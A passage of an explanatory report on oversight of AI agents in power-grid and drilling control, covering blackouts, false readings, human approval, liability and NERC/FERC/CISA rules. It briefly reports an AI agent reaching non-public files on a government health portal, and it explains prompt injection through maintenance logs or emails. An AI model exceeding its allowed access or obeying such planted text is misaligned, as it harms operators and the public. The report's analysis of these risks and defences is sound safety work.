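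Some of these plants may have disconnected at voltages that the grid allowed. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the last reading at one connection near Badajoz was 434.0 kilovolts, just below Spain's upper limit of 435. The panel found that some plants' protection was set to trip below the required voltage, or without the delay that would let a brief spike pass. Rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose. Nobody had coordinated these disconnections, but many devices with similar settings responded to the same voltage within seconds.

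Load shedding worked as designed but did not stop the Iberian grid collapse. Engineers had designed it mainly for generation shortages, which lower the grid's frequency. When voltage is already too high, cutting off customers can raise it further by reducing the load on power lines. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that such schemes sometimes make overvoltage worse.

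EPRI also counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, and found that operators had switched one reactor six times in three hours. The software that checks a grid's security typically runs every five or ten minutes, so rapid switching can leave operators relying on an outdated analysis. Two Spanish electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, which is a reason for caution about its criticism of the grid operator. However, the expert panel also found that manual reactor switching was too slow.

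### From fixed controls to learning agents

In both blackouts, the automatic actions came from relays, fixed schemes and ordinary plant controls, and no learning agent was the cause. An agent that relieved one part of the grid could still set off the same devices elsewhere, so its simulator needs to include their thresholds and delays. A simulation without the San Onofre scheme would treat 7,900 and 8,100 amps on the northern path as almost the same, although 8,100 amps could black out San Diego.

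An agent might also have done better than the S Line scheme. It could have checked current measurements, found that the El Centro transformer was in no danger, and left the Mexican generators running. But an agent that modelled only the transformer's own network might still have disconnected generation that San Diego needed.

Agents that learn are harder to coordinate because their responses can change. FERC and NERC recommended periodic reviews of automatic schemes, since the network around a scheme can change even if the scheme stays the same. Engineers would also need to repeat the review, including the effects on neighbouring operators, whenever they retrained an agent.

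The Iberian panel recommended more automation, including automatic reactors and generators that respond to changes in voltage. These could act faster than people did in 2025, but more controllers would be responding to the same voltage, so their settings would need coordination to avoid the kind of swing in the two-line example.

### False readings

A reading can be false for several reasons. In a sensor fault, the instrument or its wiring gives a wrong value. Stale data were once correct but describe an earlier state. Manipulation means someone has deliberately changed the data.

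On 11 January 2019, a sensor fault disturbed the whole Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America. According to NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), a failed voltage connection at a Florida power station made a steam turbine's electrical output look lower than it was. NERC's *Oscillation Analysis Webinar* (2019) gives the reading as two-thirds of the true value.

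The turbine's controller compared the power in the steam with the electrical output. A large gap could mean that the turbine was about to spin too fast, so the controller responded to a false gap by closing the steam valves. Steam power and electrical output both fell towards zero, the gap disappeared, and the valves reopened. The false gap then returned, and the cycle repeated about every four seconds. This timing matched a natural rhythm of the grid, so a swing of about 200 megawatts at the plant caused swings of about 50 megawatts as far away as New England. The swings lasted 18 minutes, until staff shut down the turbine.

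A missing reading would usually have been safer than a false one, because software can detect a gap and switch to a fallback. It can also reject an impossible value, such as a conductor at −300 °C. But a plausible false reading can pass these checks and lead an agent to act with unwarranted confidence. Two-thirds of a turbine's output, for example, is normal for a turbine running at part load. In Florida, closing the valves made the apparent problem disappear, so the next measurement seemed to confirm that the response was correct. If engineers later train a model on such readings, the error can spread to other decisions.

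A reading can also be false when conditions exceed a meter's range. Three seconds after the first line tripped in 2011, the meters on the Coachella Valley transformers went off scale. When a meter shows its highest possible value, the true value is at least that high. An agent that treated that reading as exact would underestimate the overload.

Stale data can lead an agent to order the same cut twice, even if it allows for the time its orders take to work. *A Data-Driven Forced Oscillation Locating Method for Power Systems with Inverter-Based Resources* (2025) cites research showing that communication delays in solar farms' voltage control can cause slow oscillations, about one swing every ten seconds. Timestamps help an agent reject old data, but only if the clocks agree. The 2011 investigators had to correct records because utilities had not synchronised all their clocks.

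Manipulation is harder to detect than an ordinary fault because an attacker can choose false values that look consistent. The attacker can also time them to do the most harm. CISA warns that attackers can also alter an AI system's model or software, so its output may be wrong even when every sensor reading is correct. It adds that collecting operational data in one place can help attackers plan more targeted damage.

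### Untrusted text

Language-model agents have another weakness because they read instructions and information in the same form. A maintenance log, email or supplier's document may contain words that the model treats as an order, although the operator meant them only as background. Deliberately exploiting this is called prompt injection, which CISA lists among the cybersecurity risks specific to AI. Text can also mislead an agent by accident, for example when a note that a line is out of service stays in the log after the line is back in service.

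Checking the model's calculations does not solve this problem. In the design by Rojas and colleagues described earlier, a trusted solver can confirm that opening a breaker would keep every voltage within its limits, but not that anyone with authority wanted the breaker open.

CISA places language models mainly on business networks, where they may work on data exported from the control system, and places predictive models closer to the equipment. This separation reduces the danger as long as the language model cannot send commands back to the control system. If a company connects its document assistant to that system, a misleading sentence could affect the equipment.

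### Defences

Redundant sensors protect against single faults, but a shared cause can defeat them, as with the two control pods on Deepwater Horizon. The Florida plant already used a two-out-of-three vote, but all three signals depended on the same voltage connection, which failed. NERC recommends that turbine controls, including their measurements, have no single point of failure.

Physical consistency checks compare readings that should agree. Suppose 120 megawatts flow into a substation and 70 and 50 flow out on two lines. If the meter on the first line reads two-thirds of the true value, about 23 megawatts appear to be missing, far more than a substation normally loses. The check shows that a reading is wrong but not which one. A reading from the other end of the first line could identify the faulty meter.

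Inconsistent readings can also come from a real hazard. On a rig, more mud leaving the well than entering may mean a faulty flow meter or a kick, so an agent that discarded inconsistent readings could miss a kick. The Florida controller made the opposite mistake and treated a faulty measurement as a turbine problem. The plant's protection system had a separate, correct voltage measurement, and comparing the two could have exposed the fault before the valves began to cycle.

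One-way data flow lets measurements leave the control network but blocks messages from coming back in. This suits an agent on silent trial or in advisory mode, because a compromised model can't send commands to the equipment. A closed-loop agent has to send commands, so it needs to run inside the control network or have a restricted route into it. Operators can limit that route to numbers in a fixed format, such as weather forecasts, and block free text. One-way flow doesn't protect against readings that were already false when they left the sensor.

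Narrow permissions limit the damage when the other defences fail. An agent that needs to curtail one wind farm by up to 30 megawatts should not be able to open breakers, change relay settings or extend its own access. A language model that diagnoses faults may need only read access. These limits work whether the agent's error comes from a broken sensor, a bad forecast or a misleading document.

Limits on each agent do not limit their combined effect. In the earlier example, each of the 50 agents controlled only 40 megawatts, but a shared error removed 2,000. The operator also needs a cap on how much all the agents together can change within a given time, enforced by separate software that does not share their model. Setting the cap is difficult because a real emergency may require many agents to act at once.

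## Acting with and without a human in the loop

A person who approves each action can notice things that limits and sensor checks miss, such as a repair crew working near a line that the agent is about to switch on. But approval takes time, and a tired or inexperienced reviewer may approve almost anything. The case for letting an agent act without approval depends on four claims: that some failures develop faster than people can respond, that the agent chooses better than a person could in the time available, that approval catches too few errors to justify the delay, and that operators can contain the effects of the agent's wrong actions.

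All four conditions have to hold for the same action. There may be a good case for letting an agent adjust a battery on its own but a poor one for letting the same agent disconnect a town.

### How long a person has

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) sorts failures in industrial plants by speed. If a failure takes only a few seconds and gives no warning, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge argues that they shouldn't build the plant. An operator can shut the process down by hand if it can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures between these extremes, well-practised responses may give the operator some extra time.

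| Failure | Time available | Can a person approve each action? | What a person can approve in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay trip | 16–32 milliseconds | No | The relay's settings |
| Stick-slip | A few seconds per cycle | No | The drive's tuning and range of speeds |
| Kick | Seconds to minutes | Only by delaying the response | The rate of influx that triggers a shut-in |
| Line overload | One to five minutes after an incident in France, longer with a forecast | Sometimes | Which generators the agent may curtail, and by how much |
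| Transformer ageing | Months or years | Yes | A temperature limit |

The need for speed clearly justifies letting a relay act automatically, but a relay uses fixed logic and doesn't need a learning agent. Stick-slip is a better argument for a closed-loop controller, because the drive has to respond within each twist of the drill string. A driller can decide whether to switch the controller on, but can't usefully approve each adjustment.

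A kick is harder to classify, since drillers have long handled kicks by hand. In the earlier example, each minute spent waiting for approval would let another 200 litres of fluid into the well. This delay is a strong reason not to require permission before sealing the well, but a weaker reason to remove the driller, who can also act without permission.

Transformer ageing is at the other extreme. In the earlier example, shifting the load saved about 16 hours of insulation life a day. If an engineer takes a day to approve the plan, the transformer loses those 16 hours out of a remaining life of roughly ten years.

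Line overloads are an intermediate case, where a good forecast weakens the argument that the agent must act alone because people are too slow. If an agent predicts an overload ten minutes ahead and curtailment takes 45 seconds, about nine minutes remain to decide. That may be enough for an operator who has been following the area but too little for one who hasn't. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process.

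The simulated French zonal controller makes a decision every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour. At that rate, a person could approve a plan for the next ten minutes, but not each order.

Data centres, cryptocurrency mines and other very large customers can limit grid operators' ability to respond in real time, because their demand can drop suddenly or oscillate. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* (2026) summarises voluntary guidance on these customers that a NERC working group published in May 2026.

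The time available for a decision also depends on which moment it is measured from. The final cascade in the 2025 Iberian blackout took seconds, but the grid had oscillated during the previous half hour, and operators still had reactors they could have connected. Faster automatic equipment would have helped, and so would an earlier human decision. An operator who looks only at the last few seconds of an accident will overestimate how many decisions have to be automatic.

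### Approving a rule in advance

People control relays and automated well-control systems through decisions they make beforehand. They can take days to choose the influx rate that triggers a shut-in, consulting other people and testing the choice in a simulator, which they would not have time to do during a kick.

The disadvantage of approving rules in advance is that the approver has to foresee the situation, while someone approving a single action can see the current state of the equipment. In the 2011 blackout, the S Line scheme followed its approved rule and disconnected generators to protect a transformer that was in no danger. An operator with a few minutes and a view of the whole region might have refused, but the scheme acted too quickly for anyone to stop it.

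Approving a rule means less the harder the rule is to read. An engineer can judge whether a relay setting of 120% is sensible. A predictive controller is more complicated, but its limits, objective and model are written down. An engineer can read little in a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, so the engineer is approving a set of test results. That approval covers only the version and the types of fault tested, and only while the grid resembles the one in the tests.

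A useful middle ground between approving every action and approving only the rule is for the agent to announce its plan, wait as long as it safely can, and then follow a default. In the line example, the operator would have about nine minutes to object. If the operator doesn't respond, a human is in the loop when the default is to do nothing, and on the loop when the default is to act. The default should depend on whether acting unnecessarily or failing to act would be worse. Acting is a reasonable default for curtailing a wind farm, because ten minutes of unnecessary curtailment is usually better than losing a line, but it would be a bad default for cutting off a hospital.

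An agent can also carry out part of a response immediately and ask a human about the rest. It might cap the weight on a drill bit, then ask the driller before pulling the string out of the hole. The immediate action has to leave the driller free to decide either way.

### Whether the agent chooses better

As Bainbridge concedes, if engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account. The earlier simulation of a 118-bus grid gives this some support, since the controller did far better than taking no action, but that baseline is easy to beat. The drilling trials compared software with people, but on speed rather than on failures avoided.

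*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot study of a neural-network tool that recommended ways to prepare a grid for the loss of a component. In a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, one experienced participant worked through seven scenarios over three part-days, with and without the recommendations.

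The tool often recommended shedding load, which is normally a last resort, and never recommended switching lines or starting idle power stations. The participant resolved the scenarios without shedding load. An agent acting on those recommendations without approval would have caused blackouts that the participant avoided.

The participant also made mistakes. In one scenario with the tool, they found a plan in the study simulator that removed every violation. Software would have carried out the plan as tested, but the participant skipped one step on the simulated live grid, switching a reactor, because they were confident it was unnecessary. Some violations remained.

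Wenskovitch and colleagues report that the participant was generally slower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participant was slower with it in four scenarios and faster in three. One of those three has a recorded time of zero because the participant solved it from memory. The published times have no unit. If they are in seconds, the slowest run with the tool took just over 15 minutes, about the limit in the study's operating manual for correcting an emergency low voltage.

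On a five-point scale, average trust in the tool was 1.7 to 2.3 in five scenarios, about a point below trust in the written procedures. One reason was that the tool identified equipment by bus number, while operators know substations by name. These results are weak evidence about operators in general, because the study had only one participant, who saw each scenario more than once. The tool was also an early prototype, at level 3 of 9 on a standard scale of technical readiness.

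A fair test of the second claim would give people and an agent the same forecast, simulator and amount of time, and count the failures. It would also need to include situations that the agent's designers hadn't expected, where people may have an advantage. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a rereading of Bainbridge's paper, argues that common solutions to human error depend on human variability, which it calls "an indispensable asset", though the skipped reactor shows that variability can also be a liability.

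### What approval catches

Whether approval is worth the delay depends on how many errors it catches. Let q be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer stops, and H the harm from a wrong action. The reviewer also rejects a share r of the good proposals, each of which would have brought a benefit B, and the delay costs an average of D for each good proposal. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay, approval is worthwhile when:

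q · c · H > (1 − q) · (r · B + D)

Suppose 5% of proposals are wrong, a wrong action does $1 million of harm, and the reviewer stops 60% of wrong proposals. The reviewer also rejects 2% of good ones, which are worth $500,000 each. Requiring human approval then saves money as long as the delay costs less than about $21,600 per good proposal. If the reviewer stops only 20% of wrong proposals, that limit falls to about $500.

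Human approval is less useful when the agent is more accurate. If only 0.5% of the agent's proposals are wrong, approval loses money even with no delay, because wrongly rejecting good proposals costs more than catching bad ones saves. But approval is still worthwhile if a wrong action could do $10 million of harm. Operators can therefore reasonably stop reviewing an accurate agent's routine actions while keeping approval for the most dangerous ones.

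The reviewer's catch rate, c, is the hardest number to estimate. It probably falls as the agent improves, because reviewers who rarely see an error are unlikely to keep checking as carefully as they did at first. An agent that makes 20 proposals a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong makes an error about every 50 days. If four reviewers share the work equally, each receives a wrong proposal about every 200 days, after approving roughly 1,000 good ones.

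Psychologists call this tendency automation bias: people follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the software raised no alarm. A related problem affects people who monitor a system without approving its actions. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. This evidence applies most directly to a human on the loop, since a human in the loop at least knows to look when a request for approval arrives.

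Bainbridge also sees a deeper problem in asking operators to check automation that a company installed because it does the job better than they do. If the software weighs more factors than a person can, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

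Bainbridge's paper draws its argument from other people's studies, most of which predate modern control rooms. Later experiments tested parts of the argument, and Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. They defended the result in 2020 in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA stands for degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is the idea that people supported by more automation do better while it works and worse when it fails, as taller trees fall harder.

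The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated and compared this order with people's performance. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed. Awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased, with a correlation of −0.29. These correlations measure how consistently the rankings agree, not how large the effects are.

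The pattern was strongest when automation moved from interpreting information to choosing the action. In six experiments that included this change, the correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure, although the second figure seems to come from only two of the six. An advisory agent also chooses the action, and the operator only approves it, so advisory mode may preserve the operator's authority but not their understanding. An agent that forecasts the failure, simulates several remedies and leaves the choice to the operator might preserve more of both, when there is time.

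Most participants in these experiments were students, and experts may behave differently. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) describes tests of licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews' awareness rose with automation, and the study did not find the expected effects on workload or handling failures.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the simulated plant stuck while the software that guided the crew kept working, so the experiment showed how software affects a crew during an equipment failure, but not what happens when the software itself is wrong. They also objected that each group had only eight crews, and that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. The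 crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved.

The reply is convincing about what the experiment tested, but it doesn't show that the lumberjack effect applies to experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* offers some evidence that it might. That study used expert participants and a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation, and its results supported some of the laboratory findings. Grid and drilling companies need to know about both equipment faults and wrong advice from the agent, because an agent could help a crew handle many faults and still leave them badly prepared for when its advice is wrong.

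### The Pryor Trust blowout

On 22 January 2018, gas escaped from the Pryor Trust well in Oklahoma and caught fire, killing five workers in the driller's cabin. The US Chemical Safety Board found that drillers on both the day and night shifts had missed signs of gas entering the well and had switched off the rig's entire alarm system.

The Board concluded that the alarm system was poorly designed because its limits didn't adapt properly as the crew changed from drilling to pulling pipe or circulating mud. If it had been on, it would have sounded many unimportant alarms during the 14 hours before the blowout, which is probably why the drillers turned it off.

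People were in full control of the well and had much longer than a few seconds to notice the problem, so the case is good evidence that a human in the loop is not enough. It supports automatic detection, and perhaps an automatic shut-in when crews don't recognise a kick.

A closed-loop system with the same alarm limits might not have done better. It might have sealed the well repeatedly for no reason, giving the crew an even stronger motive to disable it. An automatic response, like an alarm, needs limits that suit the job in progress. The agent's owner also needs to know when someone has turned it off. If this happens often, it is evidence of a bad design, which a company will miss if it only disciplines the crew.

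### Containing a mistake

The last claim, that wrong actions do little harm, is true of some actions but not others. If an agent needlessly curtails a wind farm by 30 megawatts for ten minutes, it wastes 5 megawatt-hours of electricity and can then restore the output. If it disconnects a town for ten minutes, restoring the supply doesn't undo any harm to people in lifts or on home medical equipment. On a rig, the driller can reverse a change in rotary speed within seconds, but can't simply undo a fracture in the rock.

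CISA warns that when an AI system directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. If an agent is allowed to reduce generation by 2 megawatts a minute and an operator checks it every 15 minutes, it can remove 30 megawatts between checks. To limit the possible error to 10 megawatts, the operator would have to check every five minutes or lower the agent's permitted rate. An automatic check could catch the error sooner, provided it didn't make the same mistake.

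Good control can also hide a growing fault. Suppose the voltage in an area is slowly falling and an agent keeps raising it with a transformer's tap changer. If the agent has eight steps left and uses one every five minutes, the voltage looks normal for 40 minutes. Then the steps run out, the voltage falls, and the operator has to deal with a problem that seems sudden. Bainbridge described this camouflage and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. Displaying the number of steps left alongside the voltage would have revealed the trend in the first few minutes.

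The four claims together are most convincing for stick-slip control, where the system has to act within seconds, the physics is well understood, and the driller can switch off the small changes it makes. They are also reasonably convincing for brief, limited curtailment on a congested line. They fail for transformer ageing, where a person has plenty of time to act. They are least settled for kicks, where speed matters but stopping the pumps and sealing a well by mistake can leave the pipe stuck. There is little public evidence about how often automatic systems make this mistake in ordinary drilling.

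### What grid bodies, security agencies and drilling companies recommend

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations gives operators the final say. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as decision support, with real-time recommendations that help operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. This is a sensible starting point, because operators answer for the whole network and may have information about maintenance, weather or a neighbour's difficulties that the software lacks.

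"Final say" could mean that an operator has to approve every action, which would rule out closed-loop agents, or that an operator can always override the software or switch it off. The French zonal controllers would be compatible with only the second meaning. A policy that doesn't specify which meaning applies will probably lead to arguments after an accident.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners gives safety and latency as the reasons for limiting active AI control without a human in the loop. The latency concern seems to be about the AI's own delay, because the guidance warns elsewhere that AI systems may be too slow for the strict timing of industrial control. Advocates of autonomy usually argue instead that people are too slow. People and AI can both be too slow for the fastest failures, in which case fixed protection has to handle them.

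The guidance is voluntary and doesn't forbid closed-loop AI. Where AI is changing control logic, the guidance recommends safety thresholds, independent sensors or changes of state that create points where a person can intervene. It also suggests that companies first consider whether an established technology would work. BP contributed to the guidance and also describes closed-loop drilling as a goal, so a company can apparently take the warnings seriously and still want more automation.

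CISA warns most firmly against letting language models make safety decisions. The main reason it gives is that AI can produce plausible but false information, a reason that will weaken if models become more reliable. Misleading or malicious text in a model's input is a separate danger, and a model that follows instructions more reliably could still follow instructions from the wrong person. The warning is about safety decisions, so it leaves room for a language model to summarise alarms or explain a forecast to an operator.

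Drilling companies tend to describe a shift from human control to human supervision, as in SLB's deployment in Kuwait. Supervision, or having a human on the loop, makes most sense for tasks such as adjusting the drilling speed, where a bad choice quickly shows. Suppliers have a commercial reason to emphasise autonomy. Grid bodies tend to emphasise caution because the public is more likely to blame them for a blackout than to credit them for preventing one.

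Some people in the electricity industry expect the two approaches to converge. A post on the industry site Energy Central describes utilities starting with decision support and moving towards limited automation, delegating routine and time-critical tasks as they gain confidence. But confidence alone is a poor test, since it can grow simply because nothing has gone wrong yet.

### Conditions for real oversight

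A person overseeing the agent needs enough time, the right information, the authority to act, regular practice and a workable alternative to the agent's plan. Without these, oversight can be ineffective even if the person has a screen and a stop button.

The company can calculate how long an operator has to decide by subtracting equipment and process delays from the lead time. It should then compare that limit with how long operators take in realistic tests. It shouldn't use their average time, since half of them might need longer. If an operator can decide within the limit only six times out of ten, the system is autonomous in practice the other four times, and the company should design it to handle those cases without an operator.

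Operators need information in a form they can use. The participant in the grid pilot reported that interpreting the tool's results took longer than solving the problem without it. A useful request for approval would name the equipment, show the forecast with and without the action, give the deadline, and include something the operator can check independently. CISA suggests training staff to compare AI output with other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensor data or their own observations.

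Showing more of the software's reasoning may not be enough. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that transparency helped people when the automation controlled individual components. Their third experiment, in which the automation carried out procedures, did not reproduce the benefit. Predictive remediation agents are closer to the automation in that experiment. CISA also considers it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

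Operators have authority if they can refuse a proposal or stop the agent without finding a manager or having to prove afterwards that the agent was wrong. Drillers who lose a bonus for every hour the automation is off don't have much authority, even if the procedure allows them to turn it off. But operators can also use their authority for reasons unrelated to safety. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Monitoring is dull, and running the plant by hand lets operators use skills they are proud of.

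Manual control skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, whereas a novice tends to overshoot and correct repeatedly. Bainbridge warns that an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. The expert will also take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. The first generation to supervise an automated plant can rely on what they learned running it by hand, but later operators won't have that experience.

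Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator if that is impractical. Suppose an agent hands over control four times a year and the company has four crews. Each crew would face a real handover about once a year, which is too little practice. A monthly simulator session would give each crew 12 more practice handovers a year. The sessions should include wrong recommendations as well as broken equipment, so that the company can also estimate how often its reviewers catch the agent's mistakes. Planting errors in the live system would be a bad way to measure this, because operators would stop trusting the agent.

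Finally, operators need a tested fallback for when they refuse the agent. CISA recommends that buyers specify when AI features can be switched off and keep that control themselves, but switching the agent off is of little use if it leaves a warming line with no controller. The fallback also has to work in the same emergencies as the agent. In the hardest scenario of the grid pilot, the ordinary contingency-checking software couldn't find a solution, which left the participant with only the written procedures and, in one of the two runs, a tool they didn't trust.

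## Responsibility and regulation

Good oversight makes accidents less likely, but it does not determine who is responsible for those that still happen. "Responsible" can mean several things. Someone causes a setting change if it would not have happened without something they did. They are accountable for it if they have to explain it and fix whatever went wrong. They are legally liable if a court or regulator can make them pay for it. Software can cause a change, but only people and organisations can be accountable or liable.

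### An overnight update

Suppose a utility allows its agent to charge a battery at up to 15 megawatts. At 2 a.m. the supplier installs a new version of the model that estimates transformer temperatures. The next afternoon the agent forecasts an overload on a nearby line and plans to charge the battery at 12 megawatts, which is within its permissions. The battery draws its power through a transformer whose hot spot must stay below 140 °C. The agent checks its plan against this limit, and the plan passes because the new model's estimate is 120 °C. When the battery charges, the hot spot reaches 145 °C, gas bubbles form in the oil, and the transformer fails.

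| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | What had changed in the model, but not how hot this transformer was running | The content and timing of the update |
| Owner (the utility) | The transformer's history, but perhaps not that the model had changed | The agent's permissions, the limit check and the supplier's contract |
| Control-room operator | The readings and alarms on the screen | A switch to turn the agent off |
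| Regulator | At most, that the utility used such an agent | The rules, but no setting |

The update, the agent's order and the shared estimate may all have helped to cause the failure. Engineers can test whether the update contributed by running the old version on the same measurements. If the old version would also have ordered 12 megawatts, the update made no difference, even if its timing looks suspicious.

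The utility should be accountable for the whole arrangement, because it accepted automatic updates and let one model supply both the forecast and the check. The supplier should be accountable for the quality of the update and for announcing it. The control-room operator had no reason to turn the agent off, because the screen showed 120 °C. They are still the easiest person to blame, since they were on shift and could have turned it off.

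Liability depends on the contract and the law, and may not match either party's share of the blame. If the transformer cost $5 million and the contract capped the supplier's liability at $200,000, the utility could be left with $4.8 million of the loss even if the supplier was entirely at fault. The EU's new product liability law treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer pay for defects its updates introduce. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates individuals and excludes property used only for professional purposes, so the utility could not claim for its transformer. A householder whose freezer failed might have a claim.

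In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot argues that EU law is getting better at establishing which organisation has to explain a decision, but that this organisation often lacks the technical evidence it needs. Piernot's examples are hiring, credit and customer complaints. The problem could be worse for a utility whose model runs on a supplier's servers.

Even a developer in full control can be slow to notice what its software has done. *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities, describes an OpenAI agent that gained access to non-public files on an Australian government health portal in June 2026. OpenAI was running both the agent and the test it was part of, but took about eight weeks to learn of the access.

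### What a record must contain

Investigators could work out what happened to the transformer only if someone had kept the right records.

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Inputs, as the agent received them, with times | Whether a sensor or the model was wrong |
| Model version, configuration and permissions | Whether the old version would have acted differently |
| Forecast, including its uncertainty | Whether the agent expected the transformer to heat up |
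| Rejected alternatives and their predicted results | Whether it passed over a safer action, such as curtailment |
| Command and the equipment's response | Whether the battery did what the agent ordered |
| Limit checks, with the values used | Whether the check relied on the faulty estimate |
| Human involvement | Who approved the update, saw the plan or could have stopped it |

The inputs need to be the values the agent had at the time, even if someone corrected them later. Otherwise a replay could make a reasonable decision look reckless.

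Storing the inputs to a controller's decisions is rarely difficult. A controller that decides every two seconds makes 43,200 decisions a day. If each decision uses 1,000 measurements of 8 bytes, a complete copy of the inputs takes about 126 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping the software able to run is harder. Dvorackova (2026) points out in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that an AI system's behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on the model, and that the model may give different outputs for the same input. A supplier may also retire an old version that an investigator needs.

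A language model's explanation of its own action cannot replace these records. The grid-diagnosis agent described earlier repaired a simulated network and then gave a cause that was almost certainly wrong.

Many utilities may be far from keeping such records. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, an October article for the trade publication Utility Dive, cites an expert who said that most utilities would be unable to tell afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why. This is one person's judgement, so it does not establish how common the problem is. The article also covers AI used for maintenance and demand forecasting, where a missing record matters less than for an agent that changes settings.

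### North American grid standards

NERC's reliability standards are binding in the United States once FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards cover the bulk power system, which excludes most local distribution networks.

One standard requires the organisations that run the transmission grid to staff their real-time desks with NERC-certified operators. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through further training. There is no equivalent certificate for software, but the standard does not require a certified operator to approve every setting change, so it does not forbid closed-loop agents.

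The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) cybersecurity standards cover access and configuration. CIP-004-7 requires utilities to authorise access to important systems according to need, review it regularly and withdraw it promptly when someone leaves. It mainly covers staff and contractors, so it fits software poorly. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* recommends asking where an agent could inherit a user's privileges or increase its own.

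CIP-010-4 requires a baseline for each covered system, including its operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. A utility must authorise any change to the baseline, work out beforehand which security controls the change could affect, and check those controls afterwards. It must also test changes to the most critical systems before making them.

If the supplier in the example had installed a new software version on a covered control system, the utility would have had to authorise it. An unapproved overnight update could put the utility in breach, because the standards bind the utility and not its supplier. But if the model ran on the supplier's servers under the same product name, Ampyx Cyber warns that the baseline might not change. Even a full CIP-010 review might have passed the update, because it checks for security problems such as a newly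 opened port and would not necessarily reveal that a model underestimates temperature by 25 °C.

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* suggests reopening an approval when an AI tool gets a new model version, wider permissions, another data connection or a different point of human approval. For a model change, it suggests that the utility keep the release notes, the test results and its decision on whether to restore the old version. The advice is sensible, but it isn't a legal requirement, and it comes from a company that sells such services.

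### FERC staff's 2026 audit lesson

In October 2026 FERC published its staff's lessons from that year's CIP audits. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks covered by the CIP standards. Utilities generally had the tools under control but differed in how they managed the tools' access. The staff linked the finding to the parts of CIP-004-7 that cover granting access, revoking it and protecting sensitive information about grid systems.

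FERC's staff call these products "super intelligence" tools, but their examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, so their lesson mostly concerns general-purpose assistants that might access protected systems or information. It is weak evidence about agents that control batteries or transformers.

Another lesson from the same audits may matter more for those agents, although the staff did not connect it with AI. Under CIP-002, systems with a greater potential effect on the grid must meet stricter requirements. The auditors found contractors and parent companies controlling several companies' generators from one place. Each company had rated its own systems as low impact, but the combined control met the criteria for medium impact.

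A supplier's agent could create the same situation. If it controlled 50 wind farms of 40 megawatts each, no single farm would look important, but together they would exceed the 1,500-megawatt threshold for a medium-impact generation control centre. CIP-010's configuration rules apply only to medium- and high-impact systems, so rating each farm separately could also leave the agent's updates outside those rules.

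The staff report creates no new standard. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), the previous year's edition, states that such reports are not binding on the Commission. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) does approve a binding standard, which strengthens the security of low-impact systems and includes checks on the identity of remote users. These checks could stop a stranger from sending an agent a false update, but they would not stop the authorised supplier from sending a bad one.

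### New York's inventory

State regulators can oversee the local networks that federal reliability standards don't cover. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered 12 electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations, including each system's purpose and level of human oversight. A second filing had to describe their policies, including those on testing before deployment and the ability to override the software. Both filings were due by 16 November.

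Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls this an audit, but the order relies on the utilities' own reports. The order makes disclosure mandatory but sets no technical standard for an agent. The Commission plans to judge the policies against accepted AI governance frameworks and the utilities' legal duty to provide safe, reliable service. Utility Dive reports that Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI to spot possible equipment problems before they affect customers. This sounds more like predictive maintenance than remediation.

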